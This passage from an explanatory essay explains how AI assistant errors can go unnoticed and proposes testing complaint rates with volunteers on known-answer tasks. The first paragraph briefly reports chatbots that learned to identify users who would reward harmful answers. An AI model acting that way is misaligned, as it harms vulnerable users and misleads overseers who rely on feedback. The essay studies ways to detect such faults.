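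But errors don't always affect people at random. Credit bureaus reportedly gave influential people better service, and the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to identify users who would reward harmful answers. A fault can grow while affecting only people without an audience. Even when prominent people are affected, they have to recognise the error, and publicity may not be enough to get it fixed, as with Robodebt.

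### Checking whether a fall in complaints is real

Developers could test directly whether people have become less likely to notice errors. Before and after an update, they could ask volunteers to use the assistant on tasks with known answers, much as Jones and colleagues did, and record how many of the mistakes the volunteers report. The number of errors in ordinary use is roughly

complaints / complaint rate.

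In the tax example, 100 errors led to 12 complaints, a complaint rate of 12%. If complaints fell to six and the rate was still 12%, there would be about 50 errors, so the assistant would have improved. If the rate had fallen to 6%, there would still be 100 errors.

Volunteers who know they are in a study will probably look harder for mistakes than a busy client would, so the change in the rate is more informative than the rate itself. The test is also limited to errors that somebody can already recognise, because the developer has to know the right answers. It would miss a former spouse's larger tax bill unless the developer also checked how the returns affected people who weren't clients.
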